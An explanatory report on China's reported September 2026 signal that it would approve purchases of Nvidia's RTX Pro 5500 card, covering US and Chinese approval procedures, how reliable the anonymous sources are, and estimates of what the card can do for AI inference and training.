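# China's September 2026 Signal on Buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500

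## Why does a Chinese company need two governments' consent to buy an Nvidia chip?

The RTX Pro 5500 is a graphics card for professional desktop computers. Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for artificial-intelligence chips, introduced it in September 2026. Later that month, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) reportedly told some Chinese technology companies that the government intended to approve their purchases of the card. The Information, a technology news site, attributed this to two unnamed people. *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, repeated the report but said Reuters could not immediately verify it.

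Companies wait for a signal like this because the US government decides which chips Nvidia may send to China, and the Chinese government decides which of those chips its companies may import and use. Neither government has to follow the other, and in 2025 and 2026 Chinese officials repeatedly held back chips that the US had cleared for sale. When Reuters asked Nvidia about the September report, a spokesperson complained about both "outdated US export controls" and "China's own limits on US imports".

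### What the chips do

An AI model is a large collection of numbers. To produce a word of text, a computer multiplies its input by those numbers and adds up the results, many billions of times. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these sums at once, while a graphics processor, first developed to calculate the colours of a screen's pixels together, has thousands of small arithmetic units running side by side. The RTX Pro 5500 has 21,760 of them, as Lilly reported in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (2026). The processor has to fetch the model's numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so the size and speed of the memory often matter as much as the speed of the arithmetic.

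Companies use these chips for two kinds of work. Training builds a model from data: the computer makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly and starts again, often for weeks and across thousands of chips. Those chips must keep exchanging their corrections, which makes the links between them important. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. One user's question does not depend on another's, so a company can spread inference over many separate machines, including slower ones. (The border is blurry in practice, since much of today's training has models practise on problems and learn from their own answers, and the practising is inference.)

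The distinction matters in China because domestic chips handle inference better than training. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) describes a policy of heavily subsidizing Chinese chips for routine inference, while training the most advanced models still depends on Nvidia's software and its fast connections between chips.

Nvidia's AI hardware includes data-centre chips and workstation cards. A data-centre chip such as the H200 goes into a server, has dedicated links to other chips and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast, expensive type stacked right beside the processor. A workstation card goes into a desktop computer used by, for example, an engineer or a film animator. It uses GDDR7, the slower, cheaper memory found in gaming cards. The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of it and draws up to 600 watts. Buyers can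 also use workstation cards outside workstations. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) described an earlier card, the RTX Pro 6000D, as a workstation product that companies could repurpose for AI. Several Chinese firms had planned to buy tens of thousands of them, more than anyone would need for desktops.

### The American consent

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government keep a list of controlled goods and require a licence before anyone sends them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. The US has restricted exports of high-end chips to China since 2022. Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its performance, so Nvidia has designed weaker versions for Chinese customers, including a data-centre chip called the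 H20.

When a chip needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends largely on which review policy applies. Officials expect to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", and few exporters apply, while "case-by-case" review means officials weigh each application. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. The bureau expected to receive about 100 more applications a year as a result.

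To qualify for the easier treatment, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent people under US restrictions from using the chips over a network. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. An application without these assurances faces a presumption of denial, and the government can still deny an application that includes them.

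American consent covers the use of a chip as well as its export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) extended this requirement in November with a rule on remote access through data centres in third countries.

### The Chinese consent

BIS publishes its conditions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Chinese regulators mostly tell companies what they want in meetings. This is usually called "window guidance", a central banking term for official pressure that never becomes a written rule. In December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*, regulators were considering a cap on each company's Nvidia purchases relative to its purchases of domestic chips, and a ban on the H200 in sensitive sectors such as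 finance and energy. They would have communicated either measure through window guidance.

The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story from January 2026, describes an example of such guidance. Officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. They gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. One person who knew of the instructions called them "basically a ban for now".

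This kind of guidance is hard to study because outsiders learn of it from anonymous sources, the ministries seldom comment, and officials can reverse an instruction without repealing anything. Two weeks after that meeting, Reuters reported approvals.

At least five authorities take part:

- MIIT oversees the electronics industry. It asks companies what they plan to buy and, with the Ministry of Commerce, grants approvals.
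- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, sets conditions on purchases and reviews orders.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has told companies to stop testing Nvidia products and cancel orders, as it did with the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025.
- The General Administration of Customs controls what physically enters the country.

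It is unclear from outside which of these agencies has the final say. According to The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, the industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases by four companies by January 2026, while the NDRC was still working out the conditions, though the NDRC detail came from a single source. TechRepublic, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that the NDRC was handling approvals of server orders case by case. Even if MIIT signals support for a purchase, the buyer may therefore still need another agency's approval.

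Customs carries out decisions that others make, but how strictly it enforces them can change the outcome. Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, from October 2025, reported that officers had previously done little to stop chips as long as the importer paid the duty, even as smugglers brought in large numbers of processors that the US had barred from China. Then teams began strict checks at major ports, in coordination with the CAC, and buying against official advice became much harder.

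### The buyers and the seller

Nearly every report on this trade mentions ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao; Alibaba, which runs online shops and a large cloud-computing business; and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. All three need chips both to train their own large models and to run them for enormous numbers of users. When the US agreed in December 2025 to let the H200 go to China, Chinese officials called emergency meetings with companies including these three and asked them to assess their demand, as Liu reported in *China Weighs Nvidia Chip Purchase in Emergency Meetings With Tech Companies*.

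They were also the first companies to get approval, in January 2026, for a total of about 400,000 H200s. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a commentary from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says they are preferred because Chinese chips are neither plentiful nor powerful enough for the companies that build the largest models, whereas smaller firms can more easily turn to domestic suppliers. DeepSeek is an exception. It is a much smaller company with some of China's best-known models, and it also won conditional approval in January.

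The concentration helps explain why informal guidance works. A regulator can influence a large part of the market by contacting three companies, without publishing anything. The three companies had reportedly ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards as of October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*.

Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026* recounts how Nvidia's share of that market fell from a high of 95 per cent to about zero within a few years. The US barred Nvidia's best chips from 2022 and, for some months in 2025, even the H20. When the US allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials blocked them. The first H200s, about 20,000 of them, reached ByteDance and Tencent in the summer of 2026. In November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand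 Holds* (2026), Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing in China.

### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose a Chinese company with a popular chatbot wants to buy 10,000 H200s to train its next model. The steps below are in sequence for simplicity, but the American and Chinese procedures can overlap.

The company first tells Chinese officials how many chips it wants and why, and they can refuse. In mid-January 2026 officials were reportedly willing to approve the H200 only in special circumstances, such as research with universities, and a commercial chatbot would not have qualified. If the ministries agree, the company may still have to wait for the conditions of the approval. At the end of January, after approvals had been reported in the news, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that Nvidia had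 received no information about them and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

The seller also needs an American licence that covers this buyer. BIS can refuse it or limit the quantity. Quartz (2026) reported in May that the limit was 75,000 chips per approved company, while TechRepublic reported in August that it was up to 100,000. An order for 10,000 fits under both. Officials can also delay a decision, and MERICS noted that extra security reviews had reportedly held up some exports.

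An American licence does not oblige a Chinese company to buy. In the spring of 2026, sales that had American approval froze because Beijing had directed Chinese companies to back away. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told senators that "the Chinese central government has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips".

If the company goes ahead and places an order, Nvidia decides how much to supply, which can be far less than the company requested. In December 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. If it had divided that stock in proportion to the orders, a company that ordered 10,000 would have received at most 3,500.

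The laboratory must test the chips in the United States, so even chips made in Taiwan have to go there first. Chinese customs can then refuse them at the border, even if Washington has approved the export. In January 2026, Chinese customs told its agents that the H200 could not enter the country, in the same week that the US formally opened the way for its export.

Installing the chips is another obstacle. TechRepublic reported that by August 2026 Chinese authorities had told companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and use them remotely. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts. At 700 watts a chip, 10,000 H200s need 7 megawatts before cooling, which is manageable. The 400,000 that the three big companies had permission to order would need 280 megawatts, nearly half of the city's capacity.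 An order counts as a delivery only once the hardware arrives, and the size of a reported order is a poor guide to how many chips companies will be able to run.

Buying an RTX Pro 5500 may take fewer steps. AsiaOne reported that some industry executives expected the card to avoid US export restrictions, in which case the seller would not need an individual licence or the certifications that go with it. The Chinese approvals and the border check would still apply, and Nvidia's supply would still be limited. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* identified supply in November as the tightest limit.

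## What did the ministry tell the companies in September 2026, and how do we know?

On Sunday 27 September 2026, The Information reported that China's government had signalled it could allow some domestic companies to buy the RTX Pro 5500 (Liu, *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). Liu cited two people "familiar with the matter". Reuters and Bloomberg covered the report, but as far as is publicly known, those two people are still the only source for what the ministry told the companies.

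According to press accounts, MIIT asked companies how many of the cards they planned to buy and what they would use them for, and told some of them that the government intended to approve the purchases. The stated intention to approve made the September report newsworthy. The questions alone would not have meant much, because officials had asked large technology companies about their demand for the H200 in December 2025, and a month later Chinese customs was telling its agents that the H200 could not enter the country.

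Journalists also reported that ByteDance might order about one million cards, and that companies had until 30 September to place orders. Three weeks later, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) gave a price of about $11,400 a card, so a million cards would cost $11.4 billion. No company needs that many for its designers' desktops. If ByteDance gave MIIT a figure close to a million, officials must have understood that the cards would run AI models. The deadline was three days after the report came out, so to meet it a company had to order based only on a signal, unless it had an approval that nobody has reported.

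### Which companies were involved?

The Information named ByteDance and Alibaba in its headline. The first short Reuters story about the report, carried on the website of the American radio station 93.3 The Drive, refers to "some domestic companies like ByteDance and Alibaba", so the two are examples from a longer list, and nobody has published the rest of it. The story identifies the recipients of MIIT's message only as "some Chinese companies". ByteDance and Alibaba were probably among them, but the wording would also fit if the ministry had spoken to one of the two and several smaller firms, and the journalists had named the best-known likely buyers.

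Neither the headline nor the Reuters story mentions Tencent, and The Information's subject tags for the article include ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei but not Tencent. Tencent first appeared in the coverage on 20 October, when Reuters reported that Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had together ordered more than three million cards. That order does not show that Tencent received MIIT's message in September. It may well have been one of the unnamed companies, though, since officials had called it to the December 2025 meetings about the H200 and approved its H200 purchases in January.

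These lists may not be a reliable guide to which companies will get the chips. In July 2026, Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* reported a similar signal about the H200. The Standard's *China plans to let top AI firms buy limited Nvidia H200 chips*, a Reuters summary of that report, named Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. But the first H200s to arrive that summer went to ByteDance and Tencent.

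| Date of report | What it claimed | Companies named | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, Liu | Officials said permission to buy some H200s might come soon | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek | Two people "with direct knowledge" |
| 27 September 2026, Liu | MIIT said the government intended to approve purchases of the RTX Pro 5500 | ByteDance, Alibaba | Two people "familiar with the matter" |
| 20 October 2026, Reuters | Companies had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | Two people "familiar with the matter", and a third on supply |

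### "Weighs allowing", "could allow" and "intends to approve"

The Reuters story describes Beijing's position in three ways. According to the headline, China is weighing whether to allow the purchases. The first sentence says the government has signalled that it "could allow" them, and the next says the ministry told companies that the government "intends to approve" them. These claims differ in strength and need different amounts of evidence.

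"Weighs allowing," the headline's phrase, means the government has not decided. It would be true if a few officials were discussing the card and most of them were against it. "Could allow" is weaker still if taken literally, because Beijing could always allow a purchase, but "signaled" adds that officials had given companies some reason to expect a yes. "Intends to approve" describes a decision that someone has made but not yet carried out. It is also the only one of the three phrases that reports what officials told companies, which makes it the easiest to get wrong. If MIIT had only asked for purchase plans, and a manager at one of the companies took the question as encouragement, "weighs allowing" would still be accurate but "intends to approve" would be false.

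All three can be true at once, because MIIT does not decide alone. It could have intended to approve the RTX Pro 5500 while other agencies were still undecided, much as the NDRC reportedly lagged behind the ministries over the H200 in January. The Information's editors may have known of something like this when they put a cautious headline on a report that made a stronger claim, or they may just have been careful with a story that had two sources.

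The evidence supports, at most, the claim that MIIT told some companies what it intended to do. If Beijing rejected the card in 2027, that would not show that the September report was wrong, because officials can change their minds.

Of two later retellings, one made the original claim broader and the other made it narrower and less certain. Sputnik's *中國或將對英偉達開放市場* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency two days after the original, has a title that means "China may open its market to Nvidia". The article attributes the news to "multiple media", though its account of the ministry's message matches The Information's. ifeng's *英伟达从字节、阿里和腾讯获得价值350亿美元芯片订单* (2026), which the technology outlet Bianews posted on the Chinese news portal in October, describes an earlier article as being about whether Beijing would let ByteDance buy the card. Counting such articles as separate confirmations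 would make the claim seem much better supported than it is.

### What is missing from the accounts

No account gives the date MIIT spoke to the companies. Nvidia introduced the card only in September, so if the ministry waited for the launch, the conversations were at most a few weeks old when the report appeared. We also don't know whether officials held a meeting, telephoned or wrote, or how senior they were. The press could write "the ministry told companies" whether a department head passed on an agreed decision or a junior official gave an impression.

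The criteria for approval are also unknown. MIIT asked about uses, which suggests that the intended use of the cards might affect its decision. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, summarised Reuters' later reporting that the companies wanted the cards mainly for inference, and presumably they told the ministry something similar. No known report establishes whether an approval would bar them from using the cards for training. Sputnik noted that it was unclear whether approval would cover many companies or only particular buyers and uses.

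The signal's meaning also depends heavily on how many cards MIIT intended to approve. With ten thousand cards per company, ByteDance could run a trial or a small service. Approving the million that ByteDance reportedly considered would admit foreign hardware on a scale that Chinese chipmakers would notice. Liu's July report on the H200 included the word "limited". The September headline does not, but that does not establish that MIIT was ready to approve whatever companies asked for.

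We know of no published document setting out the guidance. Informal guidance normally goes unpublished, so this does not count against the report, but it means companies have no text to show a customs officer.

### How good are two anonymous sources?

"Familiar with the matter" can describe someone who attended the meeting with MIIT or someone who heard about it from a colleague. For the July report on the H200, The Standard cited two people "with direct knowledge of the matter", which usually means that they took part or saw the instructions themselves. If the labels are taken at face value, the September report's sources had slightly less direct knowledge than the July report's. But news organisations don't apply these labels uniformly, and the difference could be an accident of editing.

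The two sources may not be independent either. Two employees of one company who attended the same briefing would count as two sources, but if that company had misunderstood the ministry, both would repeat the mistake. Some possible sources also had something to gain. A distributor collecting orders before the end of September would have wanted customers to believe that approval was coming, and a Chinese official might have wanted to see how Washington reacted. There is no sign that either happened, but readers can't rule them out without knowing who the sources were.

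The report is more credible because it identifies a ministry, a product and a message, and employees at several companies would know if the message had never been sent. We know of no public denial. Liu also reported the emergency meetings about the H200 in December 2025 and, in July 2026, that Beijing was about to let some H200s in. The July report's list of companies was a poor guide to who would receive the chips, and those that arrived by August were a tiny share of what companies had ordered. But its central claim proved right within weeks, which suggests that Liu talks to people who hear what Chinese regulators tell companies.

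MIIT probably gave some companies an encouraging message about the card. How firm the message was is much less certain, because that depends on an official's exact words, which reached the public through at least two people, a reporter, and a translation from Chinese.

### Has anyone confirmed it, or approved anything?

Nvidia is the only party known to have commented on the September report. Its spokesperson complained about both governments' limits without confirming or denying that MIIT had given a signal. The complaint suggests that Nvidia considered the Chinese limits still in force.

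Neither MIIT nor the foreign ministry is known to have commented publicly on the card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did not respond when Reuters asked them about their orders in October, according to ChinaTechNews's *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026). Silence is weak evidence in either direction. In July, China's commerce ministry, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions about the H200, and the first chips arrived soon afterwards. Companies that need one government's approval and depend on another's export rules have little reason to discuss their plans with reporters.

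No formal approval is known from coverage up to early November, when Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia could fill only about 1 per cent of the Chinese orders. Approval could still have come without an announcement, since even Nvidia had reportedly heard nothing official when news of the H200 approvals came out in January.

The lack of an approval may also reflect the delivery schedule. Stan reported that Nvidia had told customers to expect early samples in December 2026 and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. On 21 October, Nvidia's product page still listed the card as coming soon, with no public price, according to ifeng. With no commercial shipments to clear yet, the ministry could have left the paperwork for later and still meant what it told companies in September. The December samples would be the first chance to see whether customs lets the card in, although permission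 for a few samples would not guarantee permission for a million cards.

### Do the October orders confirm the signal?

The orders that Reuters reported on 20 October fit the September report well. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the buyers, and a total of more than three million cards for three companies is about what we would expect if ByteDance ordered a million. If companies had to order by 30 September, they would have placed many of those orders within days of the September report.

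But Chinese companies have placed orders like these without Beijing's approval before. In December 2025 they ordered at least $54 billion worth of H200s, more than the $35 billion of the October orders, when the Chinese government had not yet approved any of the purchases. Companies order early because they fear being left without chips if permission comes, so a large order mostly shows how much they want the chips.

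The people who spoke to Reuters also gave reasons for the demand that do not depend on anything MIIT did. Two of them said, in Stan's summary, that companies had hoped Washington would allow sales of more powerful chips, but that this hope had faded while computing capacity stayed scarce. The sources knew about prices, quantities and what Nvidia had told its customers and partners about supply, all of which someone can know from the order books without having heard anything from a Chinese ministry. The ifeng text treats Chinese import permission as a separate question from the orders.

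The orders make it less likely that regulators told companies in early October to cancel, as the CAC did with the RTX Pro 6000D a year earlier. If they had, it would be strange for three of the country's most closely watched companies to have more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards on order on the 20th. The companies evidently did not think Beijing had ruled out the purchases. MIIT might have told them it had not, they might have read as much in The Information, or they might have been willing to order first and ask for permission later, as they had with the H200.

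## What can the RTX Pro 5500 do?

The RTX Pro 5500 is a large gaming processor with a lot of memory attached. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) identifies the processor as the GB202, which Nvidia also uses in the GeForce RTX 5090, its best gaming card. Lilly noted that the two cards have the same number of arithmetic units, but the RTX Pro 5500 has 84 GB of memory and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. The RTX Pro 5500's memory also corrects its own errors, which helps on machines that run for weeks without a restart.

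Data moves between memory and processor at up to 1,398 gigabytes per second (GB/s), 22 per cent less than the 1,792 GB/s Nvidia lists for the next card up, the RTX Pro 6000. Nvidia therefore seems to have left part of the chip's memory connections unused, presumably to satisfy US export rules. PNY, which makes cards with Nvidia's chips, gives the width of the connection as 416 bits. Lilly suspected a misprint for 448, and the arithmetic supports that, because 448 bits make 14 channels of 32 bits, and two 3 GB memory chips on each channel add up to exactly the card's 84 GB.

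The RTX Pro 5500 is a "workstation" card only in a loose sense. According to 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), Nvidia designed it for workstations mounted in racks, the metal frames that also hold servers. Owners can cool the card with air or liquid and split it into two isolated halves with 42 GB of memory each, so two customers or programs can share it.

The card's computing speed hasn't been widely reported, but it can be estimated from that of the RTX Pro 6000, which Nvidia rates at 4,000 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. According to a footnote in the datasheet for a smaller card, the RTX Pro 5000 (NVIDIA, 2026), the unit counts operations on 4-bit numbers, the shortest format the chip handles, and assumes that the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. Most models don't allow that, so 2,000 is more realistic. Operations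 on 8-bit numbers run at half that speed, or 1,000 trillion per second. The RTX Pro 5500 has about 10 per cent fewer arithmetic units than the 6000, which gives an estimate of roughly 900 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

That is an upper estimate. Nvidia sold a Chinese version of the RTX 5090, the 5090D, that had all the original's arithmetic units but was about 30 per cent slower at AI work. If Nvidia has slowed the RTX Pro 5500 in the same way, the figure is nearer 640.

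### How does it compare with the alternatives?

Nvidia published the H200 figures below, and Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR figures in September 2025. Reports on the RTX Pro 6000D conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025), published before the card's launch, listed memory bandwidth of about 1,100 GB/s for an "RTX 6000D" and treated the RTX Pro 6000D as a separate product. Later coverage used both names for one card, and Reuters put its memory bandwidth at 1,398 GB/s, the same as the RTX Pro 5500's.

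| | RTX Pro 5500 | RTX Pro 6000D | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of product | Workstation card | Workstation card | Data-centre chip | Data-centre chip |
| Memory | 84 GB GDDR7 | GDDR7 | 141 GB HBM | 128 GB, Huawei's own HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,398 GB/s | 1,398 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 640–900 trillion (estimate) | Unclear | About 1,980 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
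| Link to other chips, both directions added | 128 GB/s | Unclear | 900 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 600 W | Unclear | 700 W | Unclear |
| Price | About 86,000 yuan | About 50,000 yuan | About $27,000 | Reportedly close to the RTX Pro 5500's |

The firmest price for the RTX Pro 5500 comes from Weimob, a Chinese company that sells software for online shops and marketing. On 26 November 2026 it disclosed to the Hong Kong stock exchange that a subsidiary planned to buy 5,000 of the cards. 金融界's *微盟集团旗下微盟智算拟向英迈电子、上海赋欣采购合计5000件GPU，总代价约4.305亿元* (2026) describes two contracts, one for 4,000 cards at about 344 million yuan and one for 1,000 cards at 86.5 million. The cards therefore cost about 86,000 and 86,500 yuan each, within the 85,000 to 90,000 yuan given in earlier press reports. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a little over $12,000, somewhat more than the $11,400 that Reuters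 reported in October for the much larger orders. A distributor's margin or Chinese sales tax could explain the difference.

On paper, Huawei's chip is at least as good for the money. It has 50% more memory, slightly more bandwidth and a far faster link to other chips. If Chinese companies still want millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards, it must be for reasons the table doesn't show, most likely that their engineers already use Nvidia's software and that Huawei can make only a limited number of chips.

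### Which models fit in eight cards?

Servers commonly hold eight processors, so Weimob's 5,000 cards would fill 625 of them. Eight RTX Pro 5500 cards have 672 GB of memory in total (84 GB each), compared with 1,128 GB for eight H200s.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up 1 GB. Engineers can round each parameter to 4 bits, which halves the space and usually reduces accuracy slightly. The eight cards could therefore hold at most 672 billion parameters at 8 bits, or 1,344 billion at 4 bits.

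The practical limit is lower, because the server also has to store the conversation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation, the server keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, these take up about a third of a megabyte per token. One RTX Pro 5500 can hold that model at 8 bits per parameter with 14 GB left over, enough for about 43,000 tokens, or the length of a short novel.

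DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would barely fit on eight cards. It has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits it would fill the cards' memory to within 1 GB and leave almost no room for users' conversations. The owner would have to round the parameters to 4 bits, which needs 336 GB, or buy more cards. Eight H200s hold the 8-bit version with more than 450 GB to spare. At 4 bits, the eight cards can also hold Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, but not a model with 1.5 trillion.

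A model too large for the card's memory can still run if part of it stays in the computer's ordinary memory, but the card's processor then has to fetch that part through the connector at about 64 GB/s, less than a twentieth of the speed of the card's own memory. According to 中华网's summary, Nvidia argues that 84 GB lets buyers run larger models, longer conversations or several models at once without this slowdown.

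### How fast would they answer?

A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read every parameter the model uses. Dividing memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token therefore gives a ceiling on speed. If eight RTX Pro 5500 cards each hold a slice of the model and read it simultaneously, their combined bandwidth is 8 × 1,398 = 11,184 GB/s. Llama 3 70B at 8 bits requires reading 70 GB per token, so the ceiling is 11,184 ÷ 70, or about 160 tokens per second.

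Many of the largest models are divided into groups of parameters called experts and read only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which makes it much faster than its size suggests, but all 671 billion still have to be in memory.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory needed | Read per token | Ceiling, eight RTX Pro 5500s | Ceiling, eight H200s |
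|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 70 GB | 70 GB | 160 tokens/s | 550 tokens/s |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 405 GB | 405 GB | 28 tokens/s | 95 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 671 GB | 37 GB | No room for conversations | 1,040 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4 | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 600 tokens/s | 2,080 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2 | 4 | 500 GB | 16 GB | 700 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s |

The H200s are 3.4 times as fast in every row where both can run the model, because their memory is 3.4 times as fast. These speeds are upper limits for a single user with a short conversation, and a real server would fall well short of them, especially with the RTX Pro 5500.

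One reason is that cards sharing a model have to combine their results about twice in every layer, the model's successive stages of calculation. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so each token requires around 122 exchanges. Each exchange moves very little data but adds a delay. If that delay is 20 microseconds, which is plausible for cards that communicate through the computer's ordinary connectors, the exchanges add 2.4 milliseconds to the 1.7 milliseconds of reading, and the ceiling drops from 600 tokens per second to about 245. The owner can avoid most exchanges by giving each card a few complete layers, but each token then has to pass through the cards in turn. A single user gets the speed of one card, about 75 tokens per second, while the other seven process other users' requests.

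Even 75 tokens per second is faster than people read. The low speed matters more for a program that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or for an agent that has to finish one step before starting the next.

A company with millions of users cares more about how many it can serve at once. The server can read the parameters once and use them to produce the next token for every user. Suppose 100 people are using Llama 3 70B, each with a conversation of 10,000 tokens. To produce one token for each of them, the cards have to read 70 GB of parameters and about 330 GB of stored conversations. This limits each user to at most 28 tokens per second, which is comfortable for a chatbot. Eight H200s could give each user 96 tokens per second.

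The H200s also cost more. Eight of them came to about $216,000 at the December 2025 price, against roughly $91,000 for eight RTX Pro 5500s at $11,400 each, not counting the servers. For each dollar, the RTX Pro 5500 provides about 40 per cent more memory and the H200 about 45 per cent more bandwidth. Matching the bandwidth of eight H200s would take 27 or 28 RTX Pro 5500s, which would draw about 16.5 kilowatts, compared with 5.6 for the H200s. The RTX Pro 5500 is a reasonable purchase for a company that needs to fit a model into memory and can accept moderate speed, but the H200 is better for a company that is free to buy either and runs big models all day.

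The RTX Pro 5500 is better suited to generating images and video than to chat. Image and video models tend to be smaller than chat models. Wan 2.1, a video model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 14 billion parameters and takes up 28 GB even at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one card and the slow links between cards hardly matter. These models also work on a whole picture or clip at once, doing a lot of arithmetic for each parameter they read, so memory bandwidth matters less. The card also has three built-in video encoders for compressing finished clips, while the H200 has none.

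Weimob's plan follows this pattern. Its customers want AI-generated pictures and short marketing videos, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026), and the company intends to rent out any spare capacity. Nvidia markets a closely related card for this kind of work. The target workloads in the datasheet for NVIDIA's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* include inference with models that handle both images and text.

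### Why do slow links hurt training?

Training takes far more memory than inference because, along with each parameter, the computer stores a correction and running averages of earlier corrections. Together these usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. One RTX Pro 5500 can hold all of this for a model with 4 billion parameters (64 GB), with 20 GB left for the calculation, but not for a model with 6 billion (96 GB).

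With a model that small, every card can keep a full copy and work on different text, and the cards only have to average their corrections at the end of each step. For 4 billion parameters, the corrections take up 8 GB. With the standard method, each of eight cards has to send 14 GB, which takes 0.22 seconds at 64 GB/s in each direction. If each card processes 16,000 tokens per step, its arithmetic takes about two seconds, assuming 200 trillion useful operations per second. The exchange adds about a tenth to that time, but good software can avoid much of the delay by sending the first corrections while the card is still calculating the rest.

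Training a large model requires the cards to communicate far more often. Llama 3 70B needs 1,120 GB for training, more than the combined memory of 13 cards, so the model has to be split across them. One common method splits each layer among eight cards, which must exchange intermediate results before any of them can start the next layer. For one layer and 16,000 tokens, each RTX Pro 5500 spends about 54 milliseconds on the arithmetic and another 29 on the exchanges. An H200, at twice the useful speed, needs about 27 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 4 for the exchanges. The RTX Pro 5500s therefore spend more than a third of the time waiting, and software can't easily run the exchanges during the arithmetic, because the next calculation needs the results.

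This handicap applies mainly inside the server. Nvidia's fast links usually join eight H200s. Data going beyond those eight travels over a network that a buyer could also install for workstation cards. Engineers can work around slow links to some extent. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, export versions of an older Nvidia chip with links slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s, and wrote its own software so that the chips could calculate while exchanging data. But the RTX Pro 5500's connection has less than a third of the H800's bandwidth.

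A company could also split the work by type, using RTX Pro 5500 cards to produce the practice answers a model learns from and a smaller number of H200s or rented chips to calculate the corrections to the model.

### What did the December tests find?

*Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training* (Liu, 2 December 2026) reported that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had recently found they could train AI models on Nvidia's desktop chips by connecting large numbers of them. It cited three people with direct knowledge of the matter. The September report on the ministry's signal cited two people and described their knowledge less strongly. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), published by the Korean news site iNews24, added that the companies had confirmed in early tests that many linked RTX Pro 5500 cards could pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first and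 most demanding stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

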